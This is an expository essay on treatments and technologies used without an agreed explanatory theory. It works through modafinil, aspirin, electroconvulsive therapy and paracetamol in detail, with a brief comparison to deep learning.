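# Technologies and treatments that work without an explanatory theory

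## What it means to rely on something without a theory of it

Some medical treatments and engineering methods have been used for generations without an agreed explanation of why they work. Psychiatrists, anaesthetists and pipeline engineers all rely on such practices, and people who build and use artificial intelligence have more recently come to do the same. This matters for safety because an explanation lets people work out the conditions under which a practice will stop working. Without one, they need another way to find those conditions, or a way to survive encountering them unexpectedly.

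Modafinil is a prescription drug that keeps people awake, but how it does so is unknown. The manufacturer Teva's label for US doctors, *Highlights of Prescribing Information* (November 2018), states that "The mechanism(s) through which modafinil promotes wakefulness is unknown." This edition appeared twenty years after the drug's first US approval, and the January 2004 edition, *Provigil PI*, has almost the same sentence. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2017), a prescription label must summarise the established mechanism or, if nobody knows it, state that the information is lacking. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which licenses drugs in the United States, does not require a known mechanism for approval. It asks for evidence of safety and some efficacy, and according to the review *Computational analyses of mechanism of action (MoA)*, a well-understood mechanism may at most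 shorten or replace the second phase of trials.

### Four questions about one drug

A user of any practice can ask whether it works, how much to use, why it works, and when it will fail or do harm. For modafinil, each question has some answer, but the answers vary a good deal in quality.

Researchers use trials and other measurements to find out whether modafinil works, for whom and at what dose. The FDA has approved it for adults whose sleepiness comes from narcolepsy, obstructive sleep apnoea or shift work, and Teva reports placebo-controlled trials in all three conditions. Researchers found no statistically significant benefit in a six-week trial of children and adolescents with narcolepsy, in which 123 took the drug and 42 took a placebo. Adults take 200 mg once a day. Patients have tolerated 400 mg well, but there is no consistent evidence that it helps more. People with severe liver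 disease take half the usual dose, because in a study of nine patients with cirrhosis, the drug's steady concentration was twice the normal level.

Experiments on why modafinil works have produced findings that nobody has fitted into one account. The drug binds to the dopamine transporter, a protein that clears the signalling chemical dopamine from the gaps between nerve cells, and it does not keep mice awake if they lack that protein. These results suggest that modafinil works through dopamine. However, haloperidol, which blocks dopamine receptors and counteracts the wakefulness that amphetamine produces, does not counteract modafinil's in rats. Prazosin, which blocks a receptor for a different group of signalling chemicals, does weaken modafinil's effect.

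A few patients who take the drug develop skin reactions that can kill, and Teva knows of no factor that predicts who will have one or how severe it will be. Nearly all the serious rashes began one to five weeks into treatment, but isolated cases came after as long as three months, so a patient who has passed the early weeks can't count on being safe. Doctors can't reliably tell at the outset which rashes will become dangerous, so the instruction is to stop the drug at the first rash of any kind, unless the cause is clearly something else. Stopping may still come too late. The rule substitutes for knowledge that doctors lack, and as a result some people with harmless rashes lose a drug that was helping them.

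The problem is worse when the harm is rare. Manufacturers had tested modafinil for safety in about 3,500 people. The background rate of the most serious skin reactions is one or two cases per million people per year, and trials of that size can miss even a large relative increase in such a rare event. The evidence that modafinil raises the rate came from reports made after the drug went on sale.

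Pharmacologists understand some of modafinil's actions on the body, even though they don't know how it keeps people awake. For instance, they know that it stimulates liver enzymes that break down certain contraceptive hormones, and a study in volunteers measured an 18% fall in exposure to one of them. This knowledge lets them warn patients to use another method of contraception during treatment and for a month afterwards. Even a full explanation of the wakefulness might not explain the rash.

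### Mechanism, theory, law and record

Ordinary speech often fails to distinguish several kinds of knowledge that need separate names. A *mechanism* is the series of causes inside a system that leads from an intervention to its effect. On a bicycle, the foot pushes the pedal, the pedal turns the chain, and the chain turns the wheel. An *explanatory theory* is an agreed account that lets people derive why a practice works and when it will stop working. Anyone who knows that water expands as it freezes can explain why a full bottle cracks in the freezer and predict, without trying it, that a bottle with enough room at the top should not crack.

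An *empirical law* is a predictive formula that people have fitted to measurements but not derived from a mechanism. A cook who allows forty minutes per kilogram of meat, plus another twenty minutes, is relying on one. Its *range of validity* is the range of conditions in which people have tested it and found that it holds. For the cook's rule, that might be joints of one to three kilograms in a domestic oven. The formula doesn't include these limits, so a cook can't tell from it that a whole ox is outside them. A *track record* is a count of a practice's uses and failures, such as an insurer's record of a driver's years on the road and number of claims.

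None of this makes an empirical law second-rate knowledge. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, count the laws of Hooke, Boyle and Ohm among the simple empirical laws of physics. They add that every branch of physical science breaks down outside a certain regime, and that teachers teach these limits along with the science. Schoolchildren learn Hooke's law, that a spring stretches in proportion to its load, and also know that a spring can be pulled too far for the law to hold.

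The practical difference between a law and a theory appears in untested conditions. People who have only a fitted formula or a good record have little reason for confidence there, while a theory, if it is right, can give them some. Practices without a theory also differ from one another, since engineers often have a formula that predicts the result where doctors have only past cases.

### Deep learning

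Deep learning is the technique behind present-day AI systems, including chatbots. It uses a neural network, which is in effect a very long formula arranged in layers, to turn an input, such as the beginning of a sentence, into an output, such as a guess at the next word. The formula contains adjustable numbers called weights, which start at random values. During training, a computer runs the formula on examples, measures how far the outputs are from the desired ones, and shifts the weights slightly to reduce the error, repeating this process many times. The resulting network can perform well on new inputs, though no programmer wrote the rules for doing so.

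People often call such a network a *black box*, meaning a system whose inputs and outputs its users can observe but whose inner workings they do not understand. Engineers can still record every weight and every step of training, so Simon and colleagues attribute the difficulty to complexity rather than opacity. They judge that no unified scientific framework explains why trained networks perform so well, and that engineers found their training methods largely by trial and error. They expect a theory to arrive, and they point to steam engines, which came before thermodynamics and helped to prompt it. The legal scholar Jonathan Zittrain is more worried, and uses the term "intellectual debt" for what people accumulate when they adopt answers before they have explanations.

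### How common the situation is in medicine

Medicine has many treatments that lack an explanation, though fewer than some widely repeated figures suggest. By those figures, 7% of approved drugs have no known primary target (the molecule in the body on which a drug acts), and up to 18% lack a well-defined mechanism. In *Identifying mechanism-of-action targets for drugs and probes*, Gregori-Puigjané, Setola and colleagues (2012) searched for the missing targets. DrugBank, a public database, listed no primary target for 127 of its 1,382 approved drugs. The researchers excluded 49 of these because looking for a target made little sense or their method was unsuitable, including diagnostic agents, drugs applied to the skin and very large molecules, which left 78 to investigate.

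The team then compared the chemical structure of each drug with compounds already known to bind to any of about 2,500 targets. A close resemblance suggested a shared target, which they tried to confirm in the published literature. For most of the 78 drugs, the target had already been published but was missing from the database. After this search and an update to DrugBank, only 13 approved drugs, under 1%, had no sensible target. In a second collection, of 1,431 drugs approved around the world, the number without a target fell from 352 to 44.

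The old 7% is thus too high, at least as a count of drugs with no known target. The new figure is also easy to misread, because a drug with a known target can still have an unknown mechanism. As Gregori-Puigjané and colleagues note about their own results, showing that a drug binds to a protein does not show that the binding produces the benefit. Modafinil, for example, has a plausible target in the dopamine transporter, but its mechanism is unknown. Accepted targets can also be wrong. Pharmacologists had long thought that benzquinamide, an anti-nausea drug, acted on histamine and muscarinic receptors. The team's tests found no substantial action on either and showed that it bound to adrenergic and dopamine receptors instead. The drug relieved nausea despite the mistake about its targets. Metformin, a treatment for type 2 diabetes and one of the most prescribed drugs in the world, was among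 the drugs to which the team could assign no target.

More recent catalogues do not give a comparable share. *Exploring DrugCentral* lists 724 proteins through which 1,905 drugs produce their effects, but this count covers only drugs with known targets. ChEMBL, another large database, still lists some mechanisms as "Unknown", according to *Drug and Clinical Candidate Drug Data in ChEMBL*. The share of drugs without a settled mechanism is presumably well above the share without a known target, but it cannot be calculated from these counts.

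The gaps exist partly because of how chemists found the drugs. Gregori-Puigjané and colleagues estimate that at least half of all drugs date from a time when researchers tested compounds on whole tissues and rarely on isolated proteins. Sadri (2023), in *Is Target-Based Drug Discovery Efficient?*, reviewed about 32,000 articles and patents reaching back 150 years and concluded that only 9.4% of approved small-molecule drugs came from target-based assays, in which chemists choose a protein first and then search for compounds that act on it. Technology Networks, a trade publication, reports a figure of 69% for target-based discovery, but that figure covers only drugs that were the first of their type and that the FDA approved between 1999 and 2013. It also includes biologics (large molecules such as antibodies), which Sadri's percentage leaves out. Neither figure measures how much remains unexplained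 now, because researchers may later explain a drug that someone found by watching its effects.

### Aspirin, and what "no theory" means

Aspirin was sold before there was a theory of how it worked, though it later acquired one. In 1763 the clergyman Edward Stone reported that he had reduced fever in fifty patients with willow bark, aspirin's precursor. According to *Novel Applications of NSAIDs*, Felix Hoffmann, a chemist at Bayer, made the first pure sample of acetylsalicylic acid on 10 August 1897, and the company began to sell it as Aspirin in 1899. Bayer's research director had tested it in animals and seen that it acted against fever, pain and inflammation, but he had no idea how.

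The explanation came some seventy years later. According to Nobel Prize Outreach's *John R. Vane*, the pharmacologist John Vane showed in 1971 that aspirin inhibits the formation of prostaglandins, hormone-like substances that act when the body is under attack. *Variability in the Responsiveness to Low-Dose Aspirin* describes how Philip Majerus and colleagues used radioactively labelled aspirin in the mid-1970s to find that the drug attaches part of itself to cyclooxygenase, an enzyme the body needs to make prostaglandins. Some authors date the explanation to 1995 instead. The choice of year depends on how detailed a causal account one requires before calling a drug explained.

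By either date, aspirin now has an explanatory theory, because blocking a single enzyme explains so many of its effects. It explains the relief of pain, fever and inflammation, and also the effect on clotting, since blood platelets use the same enzyme to make a substance that activates them. Pharmacologists also attribute the stomach trouble that aspirin-like drugs cause to the blocking of one form of the enzyme.

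Six practices are still roughly where aspirin was in 1970: electroconvulsive therapy for severe depression, paracetamol for pain, lithium for bipolar disorder, general anaesthesia, the design of pipes and aircraft for turbulent flow, and the control of friction and wear in machines. All of them have been in routine use for decades, with good evidence that they work but no agreed explanation of why. These criteria exclude folk remedies of doubtful effect, however old, and new drugs with short records.

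Aspirin's history is also a reason to read "no agreed account" as "no agreed account yet". Partial accounts exist in all six cases. For example, researchers have identified proteins that anaesthetics bind to and enzymes that lithium inhibits, and physicists have had the equations of fluid motion since the nineteenth century. Researchers still lack either agreement on how these pieces produce the effect or a way to use them to calculate the numbers that a doctor or an engineer needs.

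## Electroconvulsive therapy and its rival explanations

Electroconvulsive therapy (ECT) treats severe depression and some other mental illnesses by passing an electric current through an anaesthetised patient's head to cause a seizure. Psychiatrists have used it since 1938, now mainly for people whom drugs have not helped. Most psychiatrists accept that it relieves depression quickly, at least for a time, but they disagree on whether the benefit comes from the seizure, the electricity or something that happens afterwards.

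### A modern treatment

An anaesthetist puts the patient to sleep with a short-acting drug and then gives a muscle relaxant, so that the seizure takes place in the brain while the body stays nearly still. The relaxant also stops the patient's breathing, so the anaesthetist supplies oxygen through a mask. A bite guard protects the teeth.

The psychiatrist places two electrodes on the scalp. In bitemporal treatment, one goes near each temple. In right unilateral treatment, one goes near the right temple and the other close to the top of the head, which sends more of the current through the right half of the brain and spares the left half, where most people process language. The machine then delivers a train of pulses. The usual settings are pulses of 0.25 to 1 millisecond at 800 or 900 milliamperes, for at most eight seconds (Deng, Robins and colleagues, 2023, *How electroconvulsive therapy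 works in the treatment of depression*).

The amount of electricity needed to cause a seizure varies considerably from person to person, partly because skulls differ in thickness. At the first session, the psychiatrist starts with a small stimulus and raises it in steps until a seizure occurs. That amount is the patient's seizure threshold, and the dose at later sessions is a multiple of it. Some clinics instead set the machine's output, as a percentage, to half the patient's age. This method is rough because other factors also affect the threshold.

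Since the patient hardly moves, doctors follow the seizure on an electroencephalogram (EEG), a recording of the brain's electrical activity from the scalp. They look for large spikes that gradually slow and then give way to a nearly flat line. A course is usually six to twelve sessions, two or three a week.

### Origins

Electroconvulsive therapy grew out of a mistaken theory. In the early 1930s the Hungarian psychiatrist Ladislas Meduna came to believe that epilepsy and schizophrenia oppose each other, so that a person with one is unlikely to have the other. He thought seizures might therefore treat schizophrenia, and in 1934 he began inducing them in patients with injections of camphor, and later the drug metrazol. Some of the patients improved, but later researchers found that people with epilepsy are more likely than others to develop schizophrenia.

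Metrazol frightened patients and had life-threatening side effects, and many refused it. In Rome in 1938, Ugo Cerletti and Lucio Bini induced seizures with electricity instead, which was faster and safer. Psychiatrists later found that ECT helped people with depression, a condition Meduna's theory didn't cover. Doctors could keep using ECT after the theory was abandoned because they could see whether patients got better.

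Some psychiatrists held another false and more damaging theory, that ECT worked by making patients forget their symptoms and the events that had led to them. As Deng and colleagues recount, there was no evidence for this belief, but it led doctors to give several stimulations in a session and several sessions in a day to deepen the amnesia. The theory lost support only when researchers found techniques that relieved depression just as well and caused much less memory loss.

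### Evidence that it works

Researchers have compared ECT with a sham treatment to separate its effect from those of attention, hope and anaesthesia. Patients given the sham go through the whole procedure, including the anaesthetic, but receive no current. *Efficacy and safety of electroconvulsive therapy in depressive disorders* (UK ECT Review Group, 2003) pooled six such trials with 256 patients. *Electroconvulsive therapy* (Kaster, Rhee and colleagues, 2026) gives the result as an advantage for real ECT of 0.91 standard deviations, or about 9.7 points on the Hamilton scale, which doctors use to rate the severity of depression. If scores follow a bell curve, the average patient who had real ECT did better than about four-fifths of those who had the sham. According to a summary by the charity Patient Safety Learning, the 2003 review also concluded that ECT was probably more effective than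 drugs.

These trials are small, and researchers have run no sham-controlled trials since the 1980s, partly because many doctors think it unethical to withhold an effective treatment from severely ill people. In 2019 the psychologist John Read, with Irving Kirsch and Laura McGrath, reviewed eleven sham-controlled trials and judged their quality too poor to show whether ECT works. They called for doctors to suspend its use until better trials were done. Read's earlier review, *Is Electroconvulsive Therapy More Effective Than Placebo?* (2017), quotes another author's observation that some severely depressed patients did exceptionally well with the sham treatment. Psychiatrists who replied to the 2019 paper objected that much of it was opinion and that Read and his colleagues had not pooled the results of the trials they criticised.

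The critics are right that the sham trials are old and small, and a modern trial would be useful. But researchers have also compared different forms of real ECT with each other, and the results are hard to explain as a placebo effect.

### What dose experiments showed

In 1960 the Swedish psychiatrist Jan-Otto Ottosson gave some patients lidocaine, a drug that shortens seizures, before their treatment. They received as much electricity as a comparison group but improved less. A third group, given much more current than they needed for a seizure, improved no more than the comparison group and had worse memory problems. Ottosson reasonably concluded that patients improve because of the seizure and that the current causes the harm.

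For about thirty years doctors could follow the simple rule of causing a full seizure with as little electricity as possible. In 1993 the American psychologist Harold Sackeim and his colleagues showed that the rule was wrong for one form of the treatment. They randomly assigned 96 depressed patients to right unilateral or bilateral ECT, and to a dose either just above the seizure threshold or two and a half times as high. Neither the patients nor the people rating their depression knew which treatment each patient had received.

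| Electrode placement | Dose just above threshold | Dose 2.5 times threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Right unilateral | 17% responded | 43% responded |
| Bilateral | 65% responded | 63% responded |

All four groups had the anaesthetic, the current and the seizure, yet the patients on low-dose right unilateral treatment hardly benefited. A placebo effect should have helped them about as much as anyone else. The trial is good evidence that something in the physical treatment matters and that a seizure alone is not enough.

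Doctors could use this result without being able to explain it. They kept bilateral doses fairly low and raised right unilateral doses to several times the seizure threshold, often six. At those doses, right unilateral ECT works about as well as bilateral ECT and harms memory less. The rule is empirical and holds only for the placements and pulse widths that researchers have tried. When manufacturers introduced shorter pulses, researchers had to run new trials to find a sufficient dose.

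### Deaths

*The mortality rate of electroconvulsive therapy* (Tørring et al., 2017) pooled fifteen studies with data from 32 countries and found 16 ECT-related deaths in 766,180 treatments, or 2.1 per 100,000 (95% confidence interval 1.2 to 3.4). Only one of those deaths came from the nine studies published after 2001, which covered 414,747 treatments. The risk per patient is higher because each patient has several treatments. At 2.1 deaths per 100,000 treatments, about one patient in 4,800 would die over a course of ten. *Major Adverse Cardiac Events and Mortality Associated with Electroconvulsive Therapy* (Duma et al., 2019) counted deaths from all causes and found about one per 2,400 patients.

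Both figures depend on which deaths people report. Read (2024), in *Major adverse cardiac events and mortality associated with electroconvulsive therapy*, objects that most of the studies rely on psychiatrists to report deaths from a treatment they prescribed. At the Mayo Clinic, for example, 18 of 2,279 patients died within thirty days of ECT, and the researchers there attributed none to the treatment. In a Swedish register of 20,225 patients, 123 died of medical causes within thirty days of their last session, or one in 164.

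Register counts have the opposite fault, because they include people who would have died anyway. Many ECT patients are old, physically ill or so depressed that they have stopped eating. Comparing them with similar patients who did not have ECT addresses this problem. Watts, Peltzman and Shiner (2021), in *Mortality after electroconvulsive therapy*, made this comparison using the records of US military veterans. They found 3.08 deaths from any cause per 10,000 treatments within seven days, about fifteen times the rate that Tørring and colleagues had calculated. They then matched 5,097 people who had received a course of ECT with 10,097 psychiatric inpatients who had not. Over thirty days, the odds of death were almost the same in both groups (odds ratio 1.06, confidence interval 0.65 to 1.73). The study therefore can't exclude a moderate increase, but it makes a large one unlikely.

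ECT may also prevent deaths by suicide. Kaster and colleagues found four systematic reviews from 2025 on this question. Most linked ECT to a 30 to 50% reduction in suicide, while one found no association. The size of the benefit is uncertain because doctors choose who gets ECT, and statisticians can adjust only for the differences between treated and untreated patients that appear in the records.

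### Memory loss

Memory loss is far more common than death and much harder to measure. Patients are often confused for a while after a session. Many have trouble retaining new information during the course of treatment, and some lose memories of events from before it.

The evidence is most reassuring about new learning. *Risk Assessment of Electroconvulsive Therapy in Clinical Routine* reports that average scores return at least to their earlier level within 14 days of the last session. It also warns that an unchanged average does not rule out lasting impairment in some individuals. If most patients score higher because their depression has lifted, the average can hold steady even though a few patients have got worse.

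Tests of new learning also do not show whether someone has forgotten a wedding or a year at work. Sackeim and colleagues looked for such losses in a 2007 study of 347 patients at seven hospitals in the New York area. Six months after treatment, patients still had gaps in their memory of their own lives, and those who had had more bilateral sessions had larger gaps. In a 2003 review of patients' own accounts, Diana Rose and colleagues found that 29% to 55% reported persistent memory loss, depending on the study. Deng and colleagues, however, describe cognitive problems at six months as rare, though they acknowledge that researchers still dispute how long autobiographical losses last.

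The disagreement is partly because memory loss is hard to measure. Everyone forgets things, depression itself impairs memory, and a researcher who did not question a patient in detail before the treatment has nothing to compare the later answers with. The evidence on whether ECT leads to dementia is clearer. Kaster and colleagues found four large studies of health records, none of which showed a higher overall risk after adjusting for other differences between patients.

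### Seizure or electricity

Ordinary ECT always combines an electric current with a seizure, so it is hard to tell what each contributes. The evidence that the seizure produces the benefit comes from Ottosson's experiment, the weaker results of stimulation too mild to cause a seizure, and Meduna's drugs, which helped patients without any electricity. The main evidence against this is the low-dose group in Sackeim's trial, who had seizures but mostly stayed depressed. These findings could all fit together if the seizure has to involve particular parts of the brain. Deng and colleagues report that low-dose right unilateral seizures start in the motor cortex, which controls movement, while effective forms of ECT start seizures in the prefrontal cortex, behind the forehead.

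Researchers are now trying to cause seizures with much weaker electric fields. In one pilot study, doctors lowered the current to 500 milliamperes, and all 22 patients had seizures, regained their bearings quickly and improved. In magnetic seizure therapy, a magnetic coil triggers the seizure and exposes less of the brain to a strong field. If the seizure accounted for all the benefit, magnetic seizure therapy should work as well as ECT. Kaster and colleagues cite an analysis of many trials in which ECT did better, but such analyses rely partly on indirect comparisons between patients in different trials, so the question is still open.

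### What the seizure might change

Several explanations attribute the benefit of ECT to the seizure but differ over which of its effects relieves depression. One is that the relief comes from the process by which the brain stops the seizure. The seizure threshold tends to rise over a course of ECT, which may mean that the brain is getting better at suppressing seizures, and the same inhibition might calm overactive circuits in depression. Early studies supported this idea. Patients whose threshold rose more also improved more, and low-dose right unilateral treatment, which is ineffective, barely raised the threshold. Later researchers failed to reproduce the link between threshold and improvement. Others measured GABA, the brain's main inhibitory signalling chemical, and found either no change during treatment or a rise unrelated to improvement. The theory also does not explain why ECT helps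 people with illnesses other than depression.

Hormones are another possible explanation. A seizure makes the pituitary gland release a burst of prolactin and other hormones, and some psychiatrists have proposed that this corrects a hormonal disturbance in depression. But the size of the burst has not reliably predicted who will recover. Deng and colleagues also describe a study in which blood levels of steroids that act on GABA receptors were the same before and after ECT.

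The most popular explanation of recent decades is that ECT makes the brain grow new cells and connections. In rats and monkeys, electrically induced seizures increase the production of new cells in the hippocampus, a region important for memory. In patients, brain scans show that the hippocampus gets larger over a course of treatment. But this growth doesn't track recovery. In the first such study, of 12 patients, the hippocampus was back to its original size six months later, and the change in size had no relation to the change in mood. Studies of 66 and 92 patients also found no correlation between growth and improvement.

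Some evidence connects the growth with side effects. In two of the studies that Deng and colleagues review, patients whose hippocampus grew more did worse on later tests of memory or thinking. Van Buel, Sigrist and colleagues (2017), in *Mouse repeated electroconvulsive seizure (ECS) does not reverse social stress effects*, found changes in the hippocampus of mice after repeated seizures, but the seizures did not undo the stress effects used as a model of depression. Mice are an imperfect model of depressed people, so the human scans are the stronger objection.

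### The wave after the seizure

In 2025 Zach Rosenthal and colleagues reported a wave of brain activity after ECT seizures that doctors had missed for more than eighty years. According to the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia, where Rosenthal works, light-based imaging of mouse brains during and after ECT showed a slow wave crossing the cortex, the brain's outer layer, once the seizure ended. Nerve cells in its path became maximally active and then fell silent for minutes. Neurologists call this a spreading depolarization and already knew of it from research on migraine and brain injury. Routine EEG does not usually detect it. In patients, the team took measurements through the skull and saw waves of increased blood flow after the seizure that resembled those in the mice.

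In an interview for Horvath's *A hard reset on electroconvulsive therapy* (2025), Rosenthal describes the wave as "a kind of hard reset for the brain". The idea that the wave relieves depression is still a hypothesis. The team plans to test it by looking for the wave in patients in a clinical trial of ECT.

Ladret and colleagues (2026), in *Electroconvulsive stimulation drives cortical spreading depression dependent immediate early gene expression*, followed this up in mice. They stimulated both sides of the brain, but when a wave occurred, it crossed only one half of the cortex about two-thirds of the time. The other half had also received the current and gone through the seizure, so it served as a control. An hour later they measured Fos, a protein that nerve cells make when they are strongly active or are changing their connections. Fos had risen in the halves that the wave had crossed,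 but in the other halves it was no higher than in mice given a sham treatment.

They also found that producing a wave took more electricity than producing a seizure, and that only slightly more than half of the seizures came with a wave. If the same is true of people, it might explain Sackeim's result, because patients on low-dose right unilateral treatment could have had seizures without waves. Nobody has yet checked this in patients.

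One of the journal's reviewers pointed out that Fos also rises after any burst of activity, so it does not show that the brain has changed in a lasting or useful way. The same reviewer noted that after a wave on one side, the EEG went quiet on both sides. A wave should silence only the half it crosses, so the quiet on both sides may come from the seizure. This matters because a quiet EEG after the seizure is one of the better signs that a patient will respond. Ladret and colleagues speculated in reply that the signal may come from deeper in the brain. Another reviewer noted that they had not measured anything that corresponds to relief from depression.

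In *Multifocal Initiation of Spreading Depolarization by Generalized Tonic-Clonic Seizures*, Smirnova, Karan and colleagues (2026) caused seizures in rats with pentylenetetrazole, the drug Meduna knew as metrazol, and found spreading depolarization every time. This fits the idea that the wave causes the improvement, since it could explain why Meduna's patients improved without electricity. But if a full seizure always brings a wave, researchers will find it difficult to show that the wave matters and the seizure does not.

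### What made the treatment safer

Doctors made ECT much safer while the reason it works was still unsettled. In the early years patients were awake when doctors switched on the current, and the convulsions sometimes broke bones. In the 1940s and 1950s doctors introduced muscle relaxants, which largely ended the fractures, and general anaesthesia, which spared patients the experience of being paralysed. Doctors could take these steps without knowing why a seizure relieves depression, as long as they knew that violent muscle contractions break bones and that certain drugs block the contractions.

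The electrical changes were also based on some understanding of the treatment's harms. Early machines delivered smooth alternating current from the mains. A nerve cell responds to the first fraction of a millisecond of a stimulus, so most of that current added to the patient's exposure without helping to start a seizure. Engineers replaced it with brief pulses, and patients had less memory loss. Doctors moved the electrodes to the right side of the head because they knew that verbal memory depends mostly on the left hemisphere. They also watch the EEG so that they can stop a seizure that goes on too long, and they give some patients with heart disease drugs to limit the surge in heart rate and blood pressure.

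The remaining memory loss has been harder to remove. Without a theory of how ECT works, doctors do not know which part of the treatment produces the benefit, so any change that makes it gentler may also make it less effective. Low-dose right unilateral ECT looked like an improvement until Sackeim's trial, and patients who received it before then went through the anaesthetic, the seizures and the risk with little relief.

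In December 2018 the FDA moved ECT machines from its highest-risk class to the middle one for treating severe depressive episodes and catatonia (a state in which people may stop moving or speaking). The change covers patients aged 13 and over who have not responded to other treatment or who need a rapid response. The machines stayed in the highest class for other uses, such as schizophrenia. The order requires manufacturers to tell doctors to use anaesthesia, muscle relaxants, dental protection and EEG monitoring, and to test patients' memory and thinking before and during the course. Manufacturers must also warn that ECT gives short-term relief and that nobody has demonstrated its long-term safety and effectiveness.

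## Paracetamol, its disputed action and its liver toxicity

Paracetamol, known in the United States as acetaminophen and often sold there as Tylenol, relieves mild to moderate pain and reduces fever. It is sold without a prescription in most countries, and few drugs have more users. Pharmacologists still disagree about how it relieves pain, but they know in detail how an overdose damages the liver. Doctors have used that knowledge since the 1970s to save people who have taken too much.

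### Origins

The chemist Harmon Morse first made paracetamol in 1878, and the physician Joseph von Mering introduced it as a medicine in 1887, according to *Metabolism of AM404 From Acetaminophen at Human Therapeutic Dosages*. Doctors mostly preferred two related drugs, acetanilide and phenacetin, although acetanilide could turn patients blue by reducing the oxygen their blood carried. In 1948 the biochemists Bernard Brodie and Julius Axelrod found that the body turns most acetanilide into paracetamol, which relieves the pain. A different breakdown product damaged the blood, so patients could avoid the damage by taking paracetamol itself.

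Paracetamol went on mass sale in the United States in 1955. Hartley's *Paracetamol overdose* dates the drug's arrival in Britain to 1956. Brodie and Axelrod had identified the right molecule, but nobody yet knew what it did in the body.

### The enzyme that aspirin blocks

After John Vane explained how aspirin works, pharmacologists tried the same explanation on paracetamol. In 1972 Vane and Roderick Flower reported that paracetamol reduced prostaglandin production more strongly in brain tissue than in spleen tissue. This suggested that paracetamol blocked cyclooxygenase, the enzyme that aspirin blocks, but mainly in the brain.

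Compounds called peroxides could plausibly explain the difference. Cyclooxygenase works only while peroxides keep it active, and paracetamol counteracts them. Inflamed tissue contains so much peroxide that the drug has little effect there, which would be why it hardly reduces swelling.

However, pain relief does not follow prostaglandin levels. *TRPV1 in Brain Is Involved in Acetaminophen-Induced Antinociception* (Mallet et al., 2010) reports that paracetamol relieved pain in rodents at a dose that left prostaglandins in the brain unchanged. Ibuprofen, which blocks cyclooxygenase, lowered brain prostaglandins substantially but did not give the same relief in tests of pain without inflammation. Cyclooxygenase may still account for paracetamol's effect on fever, for which the evidence is better.

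In 2002 researchers found a third form of cyclooxygenase in the brains of dogs, named it COX-3 and showed that paracetamol inhibited it. For a time this seemed to explain how the drug works. But humans do not make a full-length, working version of COX-3, as Mallet and colleagues explain in *An Updated Review on the Metabolite (AM404)-Mediated Central Mechanism of Action* (2023), and most pharmacologists dropped the idea.

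### AM404 in the brain

Another possibility is that paracetamol relieves pain only after the body has converted it into another compound. Högestätt, Jönsson and colleagues (2005) described how this could happen in *Conversion of acetaminophen to the bioactive N-acylphenolamine AM404*. The body first removes part of the paracetamol molecule, leaving p-aminophenol. In the brain and spinal cord, the enzyme FAAH then joins p-aminophenol to a fatty acid, forming AM404. Mice without FAAH did not make AM404.

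In 2010, Mallet and colleagues showed that paracetamol also failed to relieve pain in mice without FAAH. It failed again when they disabled TRPV1, a receptor that both AM404 and the hot ingredient in chilli peppers activate. Activating TRPV1 causes pain in the skin but relieves it in parts of the brain, apparently by strengthening signals that travel down to the spinal cord and suppress pain messages on their way up. Some of these signals use serotonin, and others depend on CB1, the receptor through which cannabis acts.

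These experiments are good evidence that AM404 matters in rodents, but the evidence in people is weaker because the amounts found are so small. Sharma, Long and colleagues (2017, *First evidence of the conversion of paracetamol to AM404*) gave 1 g of paracetamol by drip to patients about to have urological surgery and sampled the fluid around the spinal cord. They found AM404 in 17 of 26 men. Fourteen had enough to measure reliably, and all but one of those had between 5 and 57 nanomoles per litre. One way AM404 might relieve pain is by reducing the uptake of anandamide, a natural cannabis-like compound, but halving that uptake in rat nerve tissue takes about 5,000 nanomoles per litre.

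Sharma and colleagues point out that spinal fluid may be a poor guide, because if the brain makes most of the AM404, the concentration could be much higher in areas that contain a lot of FAAH. That is a reasonable reply, but those areas are hard to sample in a living person.

The doses in animal experiments add to the doubt. *AM404, paracetamol metabolite, prevents prostaglandin synthesis in activated microglia* gives figures from Högestätt's group, which measured AM404 in rats at several doses of paracetamol. The tissue contained 0.14 picomoles of AM404 per gram at a dose of 30 mg per kilogram of body weight, and 10.3 picomoles per gram at 300 mg per kilogram. Ten times the dose produced about seventy times as much AM404, so experiments at high doses may exaggerate its role at ordinary ones. An adult who takes two 500 mg tablets gets about 14 mg per kilogram.

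### AM404 outside the brain

In June 2025 Maatuf, Kushnir and colleagues at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem argued that AM404 works mainly in the nerves that carry pain signals towards the spinal cord. Their paper, *The analgesic paracetamol metabolite AM404 acts peripherally to directly inhibit sodium channels*, reports that these nerve cells make AM404 themselves. A nerve cell fires when sodium rushes in through channels in its membrane. AM404 blocked two types of channel that are important in pain-sensing nerves, NaV1.7 and NaV1.8, and the cells stopped firing. It bound to the same site as local anaesthetics. Other breakdown products of paracetamol did not block the channels.

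AM404 also reduced pain behaviour in healthy rats and in rats with inflammation. In the press release *Why Paracetamol Works*, the university presented the finding as the end of a longstanding mystery.

That claim goes beyond the evidence. The experiments show that AM404 can silence pain-sensing nerves, but not that the body makes enough of it from two tablets to do so. AM404 was detectable in the blood of only 8 of Sharma's 26 patients, and measurable in three. If the nerves make their own AM404, blood levels can't show how much they contain, so testing the claim requires measurements from human nerves.

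An older result fits badly with the idea that sensory nerves produce most of the relief by making AM404. According to the 2023 review by Mallet and colleagues, paracetamol stopped working in animals when researchers blocked the enzyme FAAH in the brain, but it still worked when they blocked FAAH outside the central nervous system. If the idea were right, the second experiment should have weakened the relief, unless the blocking drug failed to reach the right part of the nerves.

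### Other recent proposals

Two other papers from 2025 concern DAGL, an enzyme that makes 2-AG, another of the body's own cannabis-like compounds. In *Acetaminophen inhibits diacylglycerol lipase synthesis of 2-arachidonoyl glycerol*, Dvorakova, Bosquez-Berger and colleagues (2025) found that paracetamol inhibits one form of DAGL and so lowers 2-AG production. They proposed that this reduction relieves pain, which is surprising because such compounds usually suppress pain. In support, they showed that another DAGL inhibitor made ordinary mice less sensitive to a hot plate, but not mice without the CB1 receptor.

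Jesus, Wirt and colleagues reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *Acetaminophen attenuates pathological pain through a mechanism that requires CB1 cannabinoid receptors* (2025). They measured how hard they could press on a mouse's injured or inflamed paw before the mouse pulled it away. Paracetamol raised that threshold, but not if the mice had first received a DAGL inhibitor. If paracetamol worked by inhibiting DAGL, a second inhibitor should not have cancelled the relief. Drugs that block CB1 throughout the body also prevented the relief, while one that stays out of the brain did not, so the relevant CB1 receptors are probably in the brain or spinal cord.

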